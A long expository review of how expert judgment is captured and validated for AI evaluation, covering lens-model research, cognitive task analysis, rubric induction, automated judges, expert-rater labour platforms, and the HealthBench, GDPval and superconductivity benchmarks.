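Later work mostly agrees with Goldberg. In 1971, Robyn Dawes compared how well a graduate admissions committee and a model of that committee predicted the faculty's later ratings of students. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) reports that the model's accuracy was 0.06 higher than the committee's. Across the paper's 52 tasks, models of judges outperformed the judges themselves by an average of 0.07. The advantage was 0.12 for models of novices but only 0.03 for models of experts, too small to distinguish from zero.

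Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, collected 259 sets of results and found an average accuracy of 0.55 for people and 0.64 for their copies. C averaged 0.05, partly because they counted it as zero in many experiments that did not report it. It was 0.03 for novices and 0.17 for experts. It was also 0.03 when the experimenter provided the cues, but 0.13 when people had to find them themselves.

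Putting the experts' averages into the equation (G = 0.68, Re = 0.74, Rs = 0.83, C = 0.17) gives about 0.48 for the expert and 0.50 for the copy. This estimate is rough because it mixes averages from different studies, but it agrees with the small advantage that Kaufmann and Wittmann found for the copy. Experts do seem to know something that the formula leaves out, but their inconsistency lowers their accuracy by about as much as that knowledge raises it.

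C does not measure tacit knowledge. It can be high because the researchers left out a cue the expert could easily have named. It can also be low when the expert's knowledge is largely tacit, because people may weight cues sensibly without being able to state the weights. The formula recovers those weights from their choices, and the equation counts them under G. Goldberg's clinicians also never met the patients, so nothing in a patient's voice or manner could raise C. A physician reading a chatbot's answer has to find the cues in the text, which is more like the studies where C was higher.

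### Rubrics and reward models as copies

A rubric with points is also a weighted sum, with the criteria as cues and the points as weights. But a rubric's weights come from what experts say matters, while Goldberg inferred his from what clinicians did. If a physician gives two criteria equal points but in practice cares far more about one, the rubric will consistently apply the wrong weights.

A reward model is closer to Goldberg's method, because it learns from choices. It can also learn combinations of features that no weighted sum can express, such as when a disclaimer helps and when it irritates, so it may capture some of what C measures. Like Goldberg's copies, it should average out the noise from tired or distracted raters.

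Neither kind of copy can correct an error that the experts share. Goldberg quotes the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser, who pointed out that if judges share a misconception about a piece of information, a simulation of them will weight it wrongly too. Copying experts is therefore a good idea when they know the right things but apply them unevenly, but it only makes their errors easier to repeat when they are consistently wrong.

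### Which ratings meet the conditions?

Reviewing code nearly meets both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions. A program passes or fails its tests, usually within minutes, and working programmers see this many times a day. They get much less practice at predicting whether a design will be hard to change in three years.

Medicine has many regular patterns to learn from, but physicians get patchy feedback. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013) note in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* that physicians often never learn whether they were right, because patients do not return, see someone else or never get a firm diagnosis. A general practitioner who is alarmed and sends a patient to hospital may hear back from the hospital, but may never find out if a patient who caused no alarm falls ill later and goes elsewhere. Physicians' ratings of whether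 a chatbot recognised an emergency therefore deserve more trust than their ratings of its advice on slow or vague complaints.

Judgments about long-range consequences do badly on both conditions. Over many years, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected experts' forecasts of political and economic events. Kahneman and Klein report that on long-term political questions the experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers, and they call the task "simply impossible". *Expert Political Judgment*, a set of notes on Tetlock's study, reports slightly better results. The experts beat undergraduates, but barely beat a rule that gave each of three outcomes the same chance. An economist can reliably check whether a chatbot's plan for pension reform misstates current law, but their view of what the plan would do over thirty years is closer to an opinion. A reward model trained on both ratings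 cannot distinguish between them.

Novel research has a similar problem. Results take years, each project differs from the last, and reviewers seldom learn how the ideas they rejected would have turned out. Reputation may not help much in choosing reviewers either. Slate Star Codex's *SSC Journal Club* discusses a study in which academics predicted the results of a behavioural experiment. The academics expected full professors with many citations to predict better than PhD students, but the professors did not. Predicting one experiment is only a small part of judging research, but it can be scored. Reviewers can still catch errors such as an invalid proof or a neutron star that is too heavy. Whether an idea is worth pursuing is much harder to judge. AI researchers count such work among *hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks*, which lack clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically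 flawed.

Rating AI output is also a new task, even for someone with decades of practice. The physician who preferred the answer telling the man to call an ambulance will probably never find out what readers of such answers do. Old cues may also become unreliable. A colleague's carefully written note may reflect careful thought, but a chatbot's writing is polished whether or not its answer is right.

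### Agreement and accuracy

When developers can't check experts' judgments against outcomes, they usually check whether the experts agree instead. Low agreement is a sign of error, because two experts who give opposite answers to a factual question cannot both be right. High agreement is harder to interpret, because the experts may share a skill or may have learned the same mistake from the same textbook.

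*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models, turns interviews with experts into automated judges. It cites Kahneman and Klein's conditions and suggests that important tasks in intelligence analysis and legal reasoning may meet them. It also cites Shanteau, who listed intelligence analysts and court judges among the poor performers. Both claims could be right, because one profession includes many tasks, but then someone has to test each task separately.

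The company's own test compared automated judges of AI news answers with the consensus of experts, who settled their most stubborn disagreements by majority vote. The judges matched the consensus well, but that does not show that the sources the experts trusted were more often correct. Researchers could find out by following up the sources' claims. For neutrality, which the company also tested, it's hard to say what outcome researchers could check, so agreement between experts with opposing politics may be the best evidence available.

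Researchers may also rely on agreement to choose experts. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, treat superior, reproducible performance as part of expertise, but note that some researchers identify experts by credentials or reputation instead. Researchers in Klein's tradition mostly ask peers who the experts are. This works when colleagues can see results, as firefighters can when one captain's fires spread less than another's, but less well when they can see only how convincing someone sounds.

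Even Goldberg's "correct" answers were diagnoses that hospitals and clinics had given the patients, so his accuracy scores partly measured agreement with other clinicians. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a harder test, in which three pathologists rated the severity of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system, from 193 biopsy slides, and the researcher compared their ratings with how many months the patients lived. The correlation was −0.001. The pathologists may have judged something else about the disease correctly, but a reward model trained on their ratings would have learned almost nothing about survival, however closely the three agreed.

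## How can unspoken judgment be drawn out?

Once developers have found experts whose judgment deserves trust, they have to put that judgment into a form a machine can use. Researchers worked on this problem long before chatbots existed, and their methods differ mainly in how much the expert has to explain.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether cities should cap rents. The chatbot gives three accurate arguments on each side but writes that "research shows" caps keep tenants in their homes, while "landlords claim" that caps discourage building. An experienced political editor grading the answer for neutrality feels that it leans towards caps but cannot say why.

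### Asking experts for their rules

The cheapest method is to ask experts how they judge answers. A developer could use a questionnaire or an hour's interview to get a list of rules, such as giving both sides, avoiding insulting words and sticking to the facts. These rules are sensible, but the rent answer follows all three and still made the editor uneasy. The unease came from a detail of that answer, which a general question about neutrality may not bring to mind.

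Builders of *expert systems* had the same trouble in the 1970s and 1980s. These programs applied if-then rules that engineers collected from specialists, often in interviews. Collecting the rules was so slow that the field called it the "knowledge acquisition bottleneck". Yuan (2026) recalls in *Tacit Signal Infrastructure* that it was hardest where judgment depended on context and fine perceptual distinctions, which specialists could not always put into words. A rubric is a similar list of rules. Although a language model can apply rules too loosely worded for an expert system, it can't apply a rule that the expert never mentioned.

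### Thinking aloud

An expert who thinks aloud says whatever comes to mind while doing the task, and someone else works out the rules. Reading the rent answer this way, the editor might pause at "landlords claim" and mutter "hm", which shows the developer which phrase to examine even though it doesn't explain the reaction.

Zupanc, Burgess-Limerick and colleagues used the method for *A competency framework for colonoscopy training derived from cognitive task analysis techniques*. They filmed 20 experienced doctors talking through colonoscopies as they performed them, then questioned nine of them about what they had done. Transcribing and sorting what the doctors say takes most of the effort.

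The method fails when a skill has become so automatic that the expert no longer notices its steps. Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, measured how much experts leave out when they explain such a skill. Three surgeons known as outstanding teachers performed a colonoscopy in front of a junior doctor and explained it as thoroughly as they could. The researchers then interviewed the surgeons in depth, listed the essential steps and decisions, and counted how many each surgeon had mentioned while teaching.

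| | Steps: said what to do | Steps: said how to do it | Decisions mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| Surgeon B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| Surgeon C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

The lists include items a surgeon might think too obvious to mention, such as obtaining the patient's consent, but also things a beginner needs to hear about, such as judging how hard one can push the instrument without causing harm. After the procedure, the surgeons also had a chance to add what they had left out.

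Sullivan and colleagues compiled their list from interviews with the same three surgeons and had no independent list to check it against. Their figures therefore show what the interviews added to the teaching, but not what the surgeons left out of both. Colonoscopy also depends heavily on manual skill, and an editor explaining how they read a text may leave out less than the surgeons did.

### Cognitive task analysis

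The in-depth interviews were a form of *cognitive task analysis*, a family of methods for finding out what experts notice and decide, as well as what they visibly do. *Stepwise development of a simulation environment for operating room teams* describes an analysis in five steps. The analyst

1. learns the basics from case reports, written procedures and videos,
2. identifies the key contents of the task,
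3. observes experts at work and interviews them,
4. checks the results and gets the experts to agree on them, and
5. puts them into a usable form, such as a table.

The task was an operation in which surgeons inject cement into a damaged vertebra. The analysis divided it into six steps, with 20 to 22 sub-steps for each profession. Surgeons and nurses shared 18 sub-steps, but anaesthetists shared only five with either group. A description from the surgeon alone would therefore have left out most of the anaesthetist's work.

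The interviewer takes the expert through the task step by step with prepared questions. The *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools* suggests asking for examples of good and bad performance at each step, errors they have made or seen, and the skills the step requires. It also suggests asking which step matters most for the patient.

A related technique, the *critical decision method*, starts from one difficult incident that the expert remembers. The interviewer usually goes over it four times. On the first pass, the expert tells the story. On the second, the two build a timeline and mark the points where the expert's view of the situation changed. On the third, the interviewer asks what the expert saw, expected and wanted to achieve at each point, and why they chose as they did. On the last, the interviewer asks "what if" questions.

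The editor could go through the rent answer by recalling when they first suspected a slant and what they had just read, then considering whether they would have passed the answer if it had said "some economists argue" both times. If so, the developer has a new criterion: an answer should introduce comparable evidence for both sides in comparable terms.

Interviews of this kind can turn up knowledge that nobody has written down. In *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, Militello (1995) studied how neonatal nurses recognise babies at risk of a dangerous bowel disease, and found knowledge missing from the nursing textbooks of the time. Researchers still use the critical decision method for similar purposes. *Using the Delphi technique and critical decisions method* (2026) describes how researchers turned interviews about recognising sepsis into training scenarios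 for nursing students.

But even a skilled interviewer cannot draw out everything an expert knows. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) covers cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens an airway through the front of the neck. Three experts taught the operation on video, and the researchers compared their teaching with a reference list based on interviews with them and three other surgeons. On average, the teachers left out 73% of the decisions, 71% of the clinical knowledge and 51% of the actions. In the interviews, the teachers described 44% of the steps unprompted and 66% with prompting. Because an expert may leave out a third of the steps even when questioned, developers need several experts to fill the gaps.

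They also take a lot of time. Sullivan and colleagues cite an estimate of 30 to 35 hours of work to capture one hour of expertise, and the EAES-SAGES framework allows three to six months and typically involves more than 15 experts. The results can improve teaching. Clark (2014), in *Cognitive task analysis for expert-based instruction in healthcare*, reports that lessons based on the method increased learning by 45% on average, compared with lessons based on ordinary task analysis. Clark is a proponent of the method and worked on the colonoscopy study.

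An expert who is questioned persistently may run out of real reasons and start making them up. The editor's remark about "landlords claim" could be a guess. A developer can test the remark by showing the editor other answers that differ only in that phrase.

### Recording the reasoning itself

Developers can also skip the list of rules and train a model directly on what experts say as they reason. Zou and Xu (2026) did this for literary judgment in *Creative Quality Alignment* after failing with a rubric. The rubric had six main dimensions, each split into two or three parts, some of which were split again. Annotators had to score the dimensions one by one, but when a paragraph did not work as a whole, they could not say which dimension was at fault.

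Zou and Xu then had a questioner talk with a literary expert and press for the reasoning behind each judgment. An hour of conversation produced 10 to 20 usable examples. They found that the most useful were those in which the expert changes their mind. The editor might say, "I first thought this was balanced, because it gives three arguments each way, but then I noticed the verbs, so I would fail it."

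They trained a small language model on about 100 such examples and tested it on 20 pairs of literary choices. It became better at telling the good option from the bad one (p = 0.041). But this was the best of seven versions saved during training, so the result could easily be luck. After training, the model also gave lower probabilities to passages from published literature. No human readers assessed whether its literary judgment had improved.

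Zou and Xu also left out judgments such as "this sentence doesn't read right", because they could not turn these judgments into reasoning a model could reuse. Their method is therefore designed for experts who can explain themselves when asked, and it discards the purest cases of unspoken judgment.

### Grading first and explaining later

People often find it easier to say what is wrong with an answer than to say in advance what a good one needs. Contrasting cases make this easier still. If the editor sees two versions of the rent answer that differ only in that one says "research shows" and the other "landlords claim", and passes only one, the wording must have made the difference.

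*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes a similar, automated method that adds criteria by comparing pairs of answers while a model is in training. Some of the new criteria were against excessive detail and over-long lists, which people's original rubrics had not covered. People may not think to forbid such things until a model starts doing them.

Grading can also change the expert's mind about what matters. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) watched nine software practitioners develop automatic checks for the output of GPT-3.5. The model had to pick out up to three well-known names from each of 100 tweets. The practitioners marked its answers as good or bad, and a program looked for checks that matched their marks. They needed criteria to grade the answers but had to grade answers to discover those criteria, and one of them said,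 "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

Practitioners added criteria when they came across new kinds of mistakes, and they also reinterpreted their existing criteria. Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift*. Two practitioners first failed any answer that listed something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more answers, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. One of the two also gave some answers bad marks only to stay consistent with earlier marks, without believing that the answers were bad.

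The study was small and used a model that is now old, but teachers also adjust their marking schemes as they work through a pile of essays. The editor would do the same on reaching a request for a speech in favour of rent caps. A good speech argues for one side, so the rule about giving both sides needs an exception the editor had not thought of.

Repeated grading takes less work than a long series of interviews, but experts have to regrade earlier answers whenever their criteria change. Repeated grading can also lower experts' standards. The two practitioners who relaxed their rule may have realised that it was too strict, or they may have got used to the model's mistakes. Their own grades cannot show which, but a second expert who had not yet seen the model's output could help.

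### Inferring the rules from experts' work

In the last method, experts do their usual work without explaining it, and someone else infers their rules from what they do. Goldberg did this in 1970 by calculating, from clinicians' ratings, how much weight they gave each test score. A language model can similarly infer rules from text and state them in words.

The results may be wrong even when they fit the data. If the editor has failed 50 answers and most of them were long, "avoids one-sided verbs" and "is short" might explain the verdicts equally well. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026), a paper from a company that builds systems of this kind, acknowledges that any limited set of observations is consistent with many accounts of how a professional thinks. It also points out that recording coaching sessions or medical consultations requires a legal basis and protection for the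 people recorded, so the method takes extra work even when the experts would have held the sessions anyway.

In *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (2026) had a language model draft a rubric from comments that reviewers had written in the margins of documents. The model used the rubric to predict what reviewers would write about other passages. Ten times, it compared its predictions with the real comments and revised the rubric. An automated judge scored the predictions from 0 to 10. Across nine tasks, the average score was 2.90 without a rubric, 4.66 with the first draft and 4.93 with the final version.

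Most of that gain came from seven tasks whose comments a language model had written from existing rubrics, so the method recovered criteria that had already been put into words. Only two tasks used comments by real reviewers, and there the improvement was smaller, from 7.98 to 8.71 for essays and from 3.00 to 3.42 for research proposals. The system also received the passages that the reviewers had chosen to comment on, so it had to predict what the editor would write about "landlords claim" but did not have to notice that the phrase was a problem.

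### A model's guidance against the experts' own

*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) compared inferred rules with rules from interviews. The study used chats in which a tutor helps a primary school pupil with mathematics and the pupil makes a mistake. Each mistake was paired with one reply from a novice tutor and one from an expert teacher.

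Other researchers had already interviewed four expert tutors using cognitive task analysis and condensed their thinking into three steps: work out the type of error, choose a strategy, and decide what the strategy is meant to achieve. Each step had a menu of options. Cho and colleagues then had GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, write three versions of its own guidance. They gave it no conversations for one version and 320 conversations with both replies for each of the other two. For one of those two versions, they also required the guidance to have three steps.

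They tested the guidance in two ways. First, GPT-4o used it to reply to mistakes in 122 new conversations. Then people with no experience of tutoring mathematics read the guidance and replied to five mistakes each, while another group received no guidance. GPT-4o scored all the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and warmth, and also scored its own replies for how human they sounded.

| Source of the guidance | Model's replies: gain over no guidance | Novices in the group | Novices' distance behind experts |
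|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99 | 0.84 |
| Interviews with expert tutors | 0.47 | 87 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o, no conversations | 0.43 | 85 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o, 320 conversations, three steps | 0.62 | 94 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o, 320 conversations, free format | 0.72 | 91 | −0.09 |

The model's replies scored 0.246 points higher with the free-format guidance than with the guidance from interviews. The gap between novices and experts was also 0.517 points smaller, which put the novices level with the experts. Both differences are statistically significant. GPT-4o's guidance was less effective when it was not given any conversations, so the conversations clearly helped. The format also mattered, because among novices the three-step version did no better than the guidance from interviews, even though GPT-4o was given the same conversations.

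The gain was mostly in warmth, where novices with the free-format guidance scored 0.818 points closer to the experts than those with the interview guidance. The difference in usefulness was not significant. The free-format guidance has eight steps, and the second is to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort. About 60% of the replies by novices who had read this guidance opened with a phrase like "Great job" or "Good try". In the interview guidance, encouragement is one of about ten options, so a novice can easily overlook it. The experts had therefore mentioned encouragement, but they or their interviewers had not conveyed how regularly to use it.

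It is also uncertain how well the scores measure good tutoring. Eight experienced tutors rated 40 of the replies, and their ranking correlated 0.79 with GPT-4o's for warmth but only 0.54 for usefulness, so the scoring was less reliable on the quality that matters more for learning. With the free-format guidance, GPT-4o's own replies outscored the expert teachers' replies by 0.675 points. The model's replies may have been better, or may have contained more of the explicit praise that the scoring rewards. The main results for the model's replies held up when newer models from other companies did the scoring. But no pupil read the replies, so nobody knows which would have taught them more.

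Cho and colleagues also tried two sets of general teaching tips from university websites. Overall, these worked about as well as the free-format guidance. But the free-format guidance was better on usefulness, by 0.40 and 0.60 points, so GPT-4o probably did learn something specific to mathematics from the conversations.

GPT-4o's guidance is a page of plain English, so the knowledge it recovered was what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge, which someone could have put into words but had not. Cho and colleagues nonetheless take their results as support for Polanyi's claim that people know more than they can tell. The experiment could not have detected any knowledge the expert teachers had that cannot be written down. Still, many experts' unspoken knowledge may be relational, and a language model can extract it with far less work than months of interviews take. The model has to be capable,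 though. When Cho and colleagues repeated the first test with Claude 3 Haiku, a weaker model, the guidance from interviews worked better.

### From interviews to an automated judge

Developers can combine several of these methods. Forum AI does so, according to Goldfarb and colleagues, all five of whom work for the company. It first interviews senior practitioners, such as former intelligence directors, about specific AI answers. As in the critical decision method, the interviewers ask which cues the experts noticed, how the answer compares with others and what would have changed their verdict. The company has conducted several hundred hours of these interviews across different fields.

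A small team then turns the transcripts into written standards and revises them until outside experts can apply them consistently. A different group of experts uses the standards to label a set of answers, and a senior expert settles most disagreements. Engineers then adjust the automated judge until it matches these "gold" labels as closely as it can, but they no longer change the standards. This prevents criteria drift, but anything the experts learn from later answers has to wait for the next revision.

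For neutrality, the experts wrote a flowchart that starts with the type of request. If the user asks for a speech in favour of rent caps, a one-sided speech counts as neutral and a refusal does not. A "should" question, such as whether cities ought to cap rents, requires a balanced answer that does not steer the reader. The standards also cover answers that attribute the two sides' claims in unequal terms, and they include substitution tests. With such a test, someone else can check for the slant that made the editor vaguely uneasy. In the rent answer, a grader could swap "research shows" and "landlords claim" and see whether the answer now favours the other side.

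Goldfarb and colleagues report two figures for each standard, measured on answers they had not used to develop the judge. Krippendorff's alpha measures how well two experts agree, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and the company aims for at least 0.67. F1 measures how well the judge reproduces the experts' final labels, counting both false alarms and misses, where 1 is perfect. F1 does not correct for chance, so the two columns are not directly comparable.

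| What the standard covers | Agreement between experts (alpha) | Judge against experts (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Type of source | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Whether a state controls the source | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Whether the answer is neutral | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Which way a slanted answer leans | 0.65 | 0.79 |

To test whether the experts were necessary, the company had two AI coding agents devise their own methods for grading sources without any expert labels. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the expert-based judge scored 0.79 at picking out the sources that experts considered bad. The two agents scored 0.03 and 0.30. Goldfarb and colleagues conclude that a capable model cannot make up for missing expert input. But the agents did not know how the panel defined a bad source, and a newly hired expert without that definition might also have done poorly. A fairer test would give an agent the written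 definitions, or a few hundred labelled examples, and measure how much the interviews still add.

Comparing an AI judge with the experts' gold labels also lets developers notice when it applies the standards poorly, which they might miss if they only gave it a rubric. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers used a small language model to rewrite criteria from OpenAI's HealthBench to mean the opposite. A judge that followed the criteria should have reversed every verdict, but the judge they tested reversed only 16.8% of them for answers written by one model and 32.2% for answers written by another. Some of the rewrites may have been faulty, although the researchers checked them by hand.

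Neither column of figures shows whether the flowchart captures what the editor knows. The experts who supplied the gold labels were applying the written standards, so their agreement shows that the standards are clear, but it would be just as high if the interviews had missed something important. To check for such omissions, Forum AI could ask experienced editors to judge new answers without the flowchart, and then examine the cases where they agree with one another but not with the flowchart.

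## How good is the expert feedback that AI developers collect?

AI developers buy ratings and rubrics in bulk from companies that hire professionals by the hour. Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026) reports that one of these companies, Mercor, places tens of thousands of doctors, lawyers, social workers and other experts in part-time contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Outsiders know little about the quality of this work. They know more about a few large evaluations, because the organisers published how the experts judged and, in some cases, how often they agreed.

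### Who counts as an expert?

For developers and labour platforms, an expert is usually someone with the right degree. In *Expertise as Proxy*, Pota (2026) interviewed people who give feedback through platforms such as Surge AI and Outlier, and found that they count as "experts" if they have a master's degree or doctorate in a relevant subject. Job titles also help. According to a Verge report excerpted by beSpacific, Surge AI advertises Supreme Court litigators and platinum recording artists, while Scale AI claims more than 700,000 graduates. Mercor also gives every applicant a 20-minute video interview, but an AI voice agent conducts it, according to Contrary Research.

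A degree shows that someone has studied a field, but not how well they can tell a good answer from a bad one. Nieman Lab reports that Outlier approached Carla McCanna, a recent journalism graduate, for a "writing expert" role. She had a master's degree and internships at a newspaper and a magazine. That may be enough to check facts and grammar, but it is not the long practice with clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein look for.

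Many of these workers are also between jobs. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, recent graduates facing a poor job market, and people who also have full-time jobs. Someone who has just lost a job still has the skill, but may lose touch with the field, as Collins did with gravitational-wave physics, if rating answers replaces practice for years.

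Pay and working conditions vary widely. Mercor pays poets $150 an hour, according to *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, a Conversations with Tyler interview with the company's chief executive. Verge reporter Josh Dzieza met a playwright who made $10,000 a month. But in a passage reprinted by Longreads, Dzieza writes that earnings depend on satisfying each platform's "mysterious recipe of productivity metrics". Another passage, quoted by Almost Social (2026), describes workers who learned at seven in the evening that tasks were available. Nobody could tell them how long the tasks would last, so they swapped tips on staying awake.

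Tired people working against an unknown productivity target probably don't give their most careful judgments. But this reporting covers the workers' experience, not their accuracy, and nobody seems to have compared ratings from rushed and unhurried experts.

Instructions can also narrow what experts contribute. Pota argues that the training method works best when reviewers converge on one solution, as they usually can in mathematics or engineering, but that it reduces expertise to remembering facts in the humanities and social sciences, where scholars are supposed to argue. A historian comparing two accounts of the causes of the First World War may end up checking dates. Pota also found that platforms grant the title of expert without explaining how, and withdraw it arbitrarily. This gives raters good reason to avoid unusual verdicts, even well-founded ones.

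### Three evaluations built on expert judgment

OpenAI built two of the best-documented evaluations, HealthBench and GDPval. Google and Cornell University organised a third, on superconductivity. The figures below come from *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026), *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) and *Expert Evaluation of LLM World Models* (Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues, 2025).

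| | HealthBench | GDPval | Superconductivity panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 262 physicians | Professionals in 44 occupations, at least five in each | 12 physicists |
| What they judged | Whether an answer meets a criterion | Whether a model's work is better than a professional's | How good an answer is in several respects, from 0 to 2 |
| Agreement between experts | Macro-F1 of 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the topic | 71% | Not reported |
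| Agreement between automated judge and experts | Macro-F1 of 0.71 | 66% | No automated judge |

### HealthBench

According to Zheng and colleagues, who compare the benchmark with their own, the physicians wrote rubrics for 5,000 health conversations, with 48,562 criteria in total and a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, so an answer can lose points for dangerous advice. An automated judge, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, checks which criteria an answer meets.

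To check the judge, OpenAI collected 60,896 verdicts from physicians on whether an answer met a given criterion. Usually two physicians judged each case, and they disagreed 22.5% of the time.

Simple agreement rates can mislead here because 77% of the verdicts were "met". A judge that always answered "met" would match a physician 77% of the time, about as often as two physicians matched each other. Macro-F1 avoids this problem by scoring "met" and "not met" verdicts separately and averaging the two scores. The judge that always answered "met" would get 0.87 for "met" and 0 for "not met", which averages to about 0.44. GPT-4.1 got 0.71, well above that and near the top of the range for pairs of physicians.

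However, the check covers only 34 criteria that physicians agreed on for use in many conversations. Most criteria in a HealthBench rubric apply to a single conversation. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench rubrics to grade the AI-written summaries above Google's search results, and 85% of the 41,180 criteria it applied were specific to one conversation. GPT-4.1 may judge these criteria just as well, or better if they are more concrete, but the published agreement figure does not cover them.

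Borgohain and Mariathas studied why physicians disagree. Differences in physicians' leniency accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case. The researchers could not predict disagreement with any useful accuracy from the medical specialty, the wording of the criterion or the text of the answer.

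Missing information was one of the few things that made a clear difference to how often graders disagreed. Other physicians had labelled some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Graders disagreed on 28.0% of cases when the conversation was ambiguous or lacked information that someone could have supplied, compared with 13.4% when the medical question itself had no certain answer and 13.2% when there was no uncertainty. If a woman asks about a headache without giving her age, one physician may picture a student and another a pensioner, and both may judge the answer correctly for the patient they have in mind.

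These labels still explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Some of the rest may be chance, because a physician might judge the same case differently on another day. No physician in the data judged a case twice, so Borgohain and Mariathas could not measure this. They cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined borderline breast biopsies repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

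### HealthBench's successor

*HealthBench Professional* (Soskin Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026) shifts the focus from health questions in general to tasks that clinicians bring to ChatGPT, such as drafting notes or choosing a treatment. One physician wrote each conversation and its rubric, another reviewed them, and a third settled what was still unclear. The developers kept 525 of 15,079 candidates, deliberately favouring those that were hard for OpenAI's models. About a third came from physicians trying to make the model fail.

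On the HealthBench Professional benchmark, GPT-5.4 in a version of ChatGPT for clinicians scored 59.0, while specialists with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, which also notes that OpenAI built the test and ran its own models on it. OpenMFM's review of the benchmark, *HealthBench Professional* (2026), shows that the gap was widest in writing and documentation, at 64.1 against 32.1. On difficult conversations from ordinary use, the model and the physicians scored about the same. As with ClinConsensus, physicians may lose points for leaving out what a colleague would take for granted.

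An unsafe answer can also get a good score. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) found that rubrics from HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and a third benchmark detect an error best when a criterion directly addresses the incorrect fact. For example, a chatbot might tell the man with the tight chest to call an ambulance and name the warning signs, but then recommend a dangerous dose of aspirin. If the physician who wrote the rubric didn't think of aspirin, the answer can still get full marks.

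The criteria can also be faulty. In *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026), an automated checker flagged 29.6% of HealthBench Professional's criteria for combining several requirements, and 65.4% as misaligned or too rigid. If one criterion gives six points for naming the warning signs and explaining when to call for help, a strict judge gives nothing to an answer that does only one. Splitting it into two criteria worth three points each would give that answer three points. The percentages are a reason to have physicians review the flagged criteria, but they depend on the checker's judgment and don't prove that those criteria are faulty.

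### GDPval

GDPval has professionals judge whose work they prefer, rather than score answers against criteria. Its recruitment was stricter than a degree check, requiring applicants to have at least four years of experience in the occupation and to pass a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. OpenAI accepted fewer than one in ten people who applied to write tasks, and the experts averaged 14 years of experience.

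Each expert turned a piece of real work into a task and supplied the finished product, such as a legal brief, a spreadsheet or an engineering drawing. Other experts reviewed the 1,320 tasks, and OpenAI published 220 of them. Models then did these tasks, and graders from the same occupation compared unlabelled work by models and professionals and explained their choices. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. Much stronger models have since come out, so how the experts judged now matters more than that score.

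Patwardhan and colleagues recorded each verdict as 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if the grader preferred the professional's, and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two graders, H₁ and H₂, is the average of

1 − |H₁ − H₂|

This measure gives 1 when two graders agree, 0 when they choose opposite sides, and 0.5 when only one of them calls a tie. Two people tossing coins would score 50%, so the graders' 71% is modest agreement for experienced people who spent almost two hours, on average, reviewing a piece of work. When other experts re-examined work by GPT-5 that had lost to a professional's, they rated the model's work as better 23% of the time.

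The automated judge, built on GPT-5, agreed with graders 66% of the time. It agreed with them less often on strong OpenAI models, which fits earlier evidence that language models favour their own output. Both kinds of agreement were highest for weak models, where the choice was easy. GPT-4o beat the professional in only one comparison in eight, so a judge that always picked the professional's work would have looked reliable when grading that model.

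In GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues exclude tasks that require extensive tacit knowledge, proprietary software or communication with other people. They also spell out what each task requires, while a lawyer often has to work out what a client needs before writing anything. When they cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. GDPval therefore measures how well models do a job after an expert has defined it, and leaves out some of the judgment that people hire experts for.

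Later users of GDPval have replaced the human graders with automated judges. In *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), three small models from different companies served as judges and agreed with one another in 72.3% to 77.2% of comparisons. This suggests that the judges are fairly consistent, but they could also agree because they share a bias.

### The superconductivity panel

Physicists discovered in 1986 that certain copper compounds conduct electricity without resistance at unusually high temperatures, and they still disagree about why. For Guo and colleagues' study, twelve specialists wrote 67 questions about these materials and chose 15 review articles. The researchers then built a library of 1,726 experimental papers, most of them found through the articles' references. Six AI systems from late 2024 answered the questions. Four could search the web, and two drew on the library.

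Nine of the specialists graded the answers without knowing which system had written them. They scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 on balance between competing views, completeness, brevity and supporting evidence. The systems with the library scored higher overall, and NotebookLM, a Google product, scored highest.

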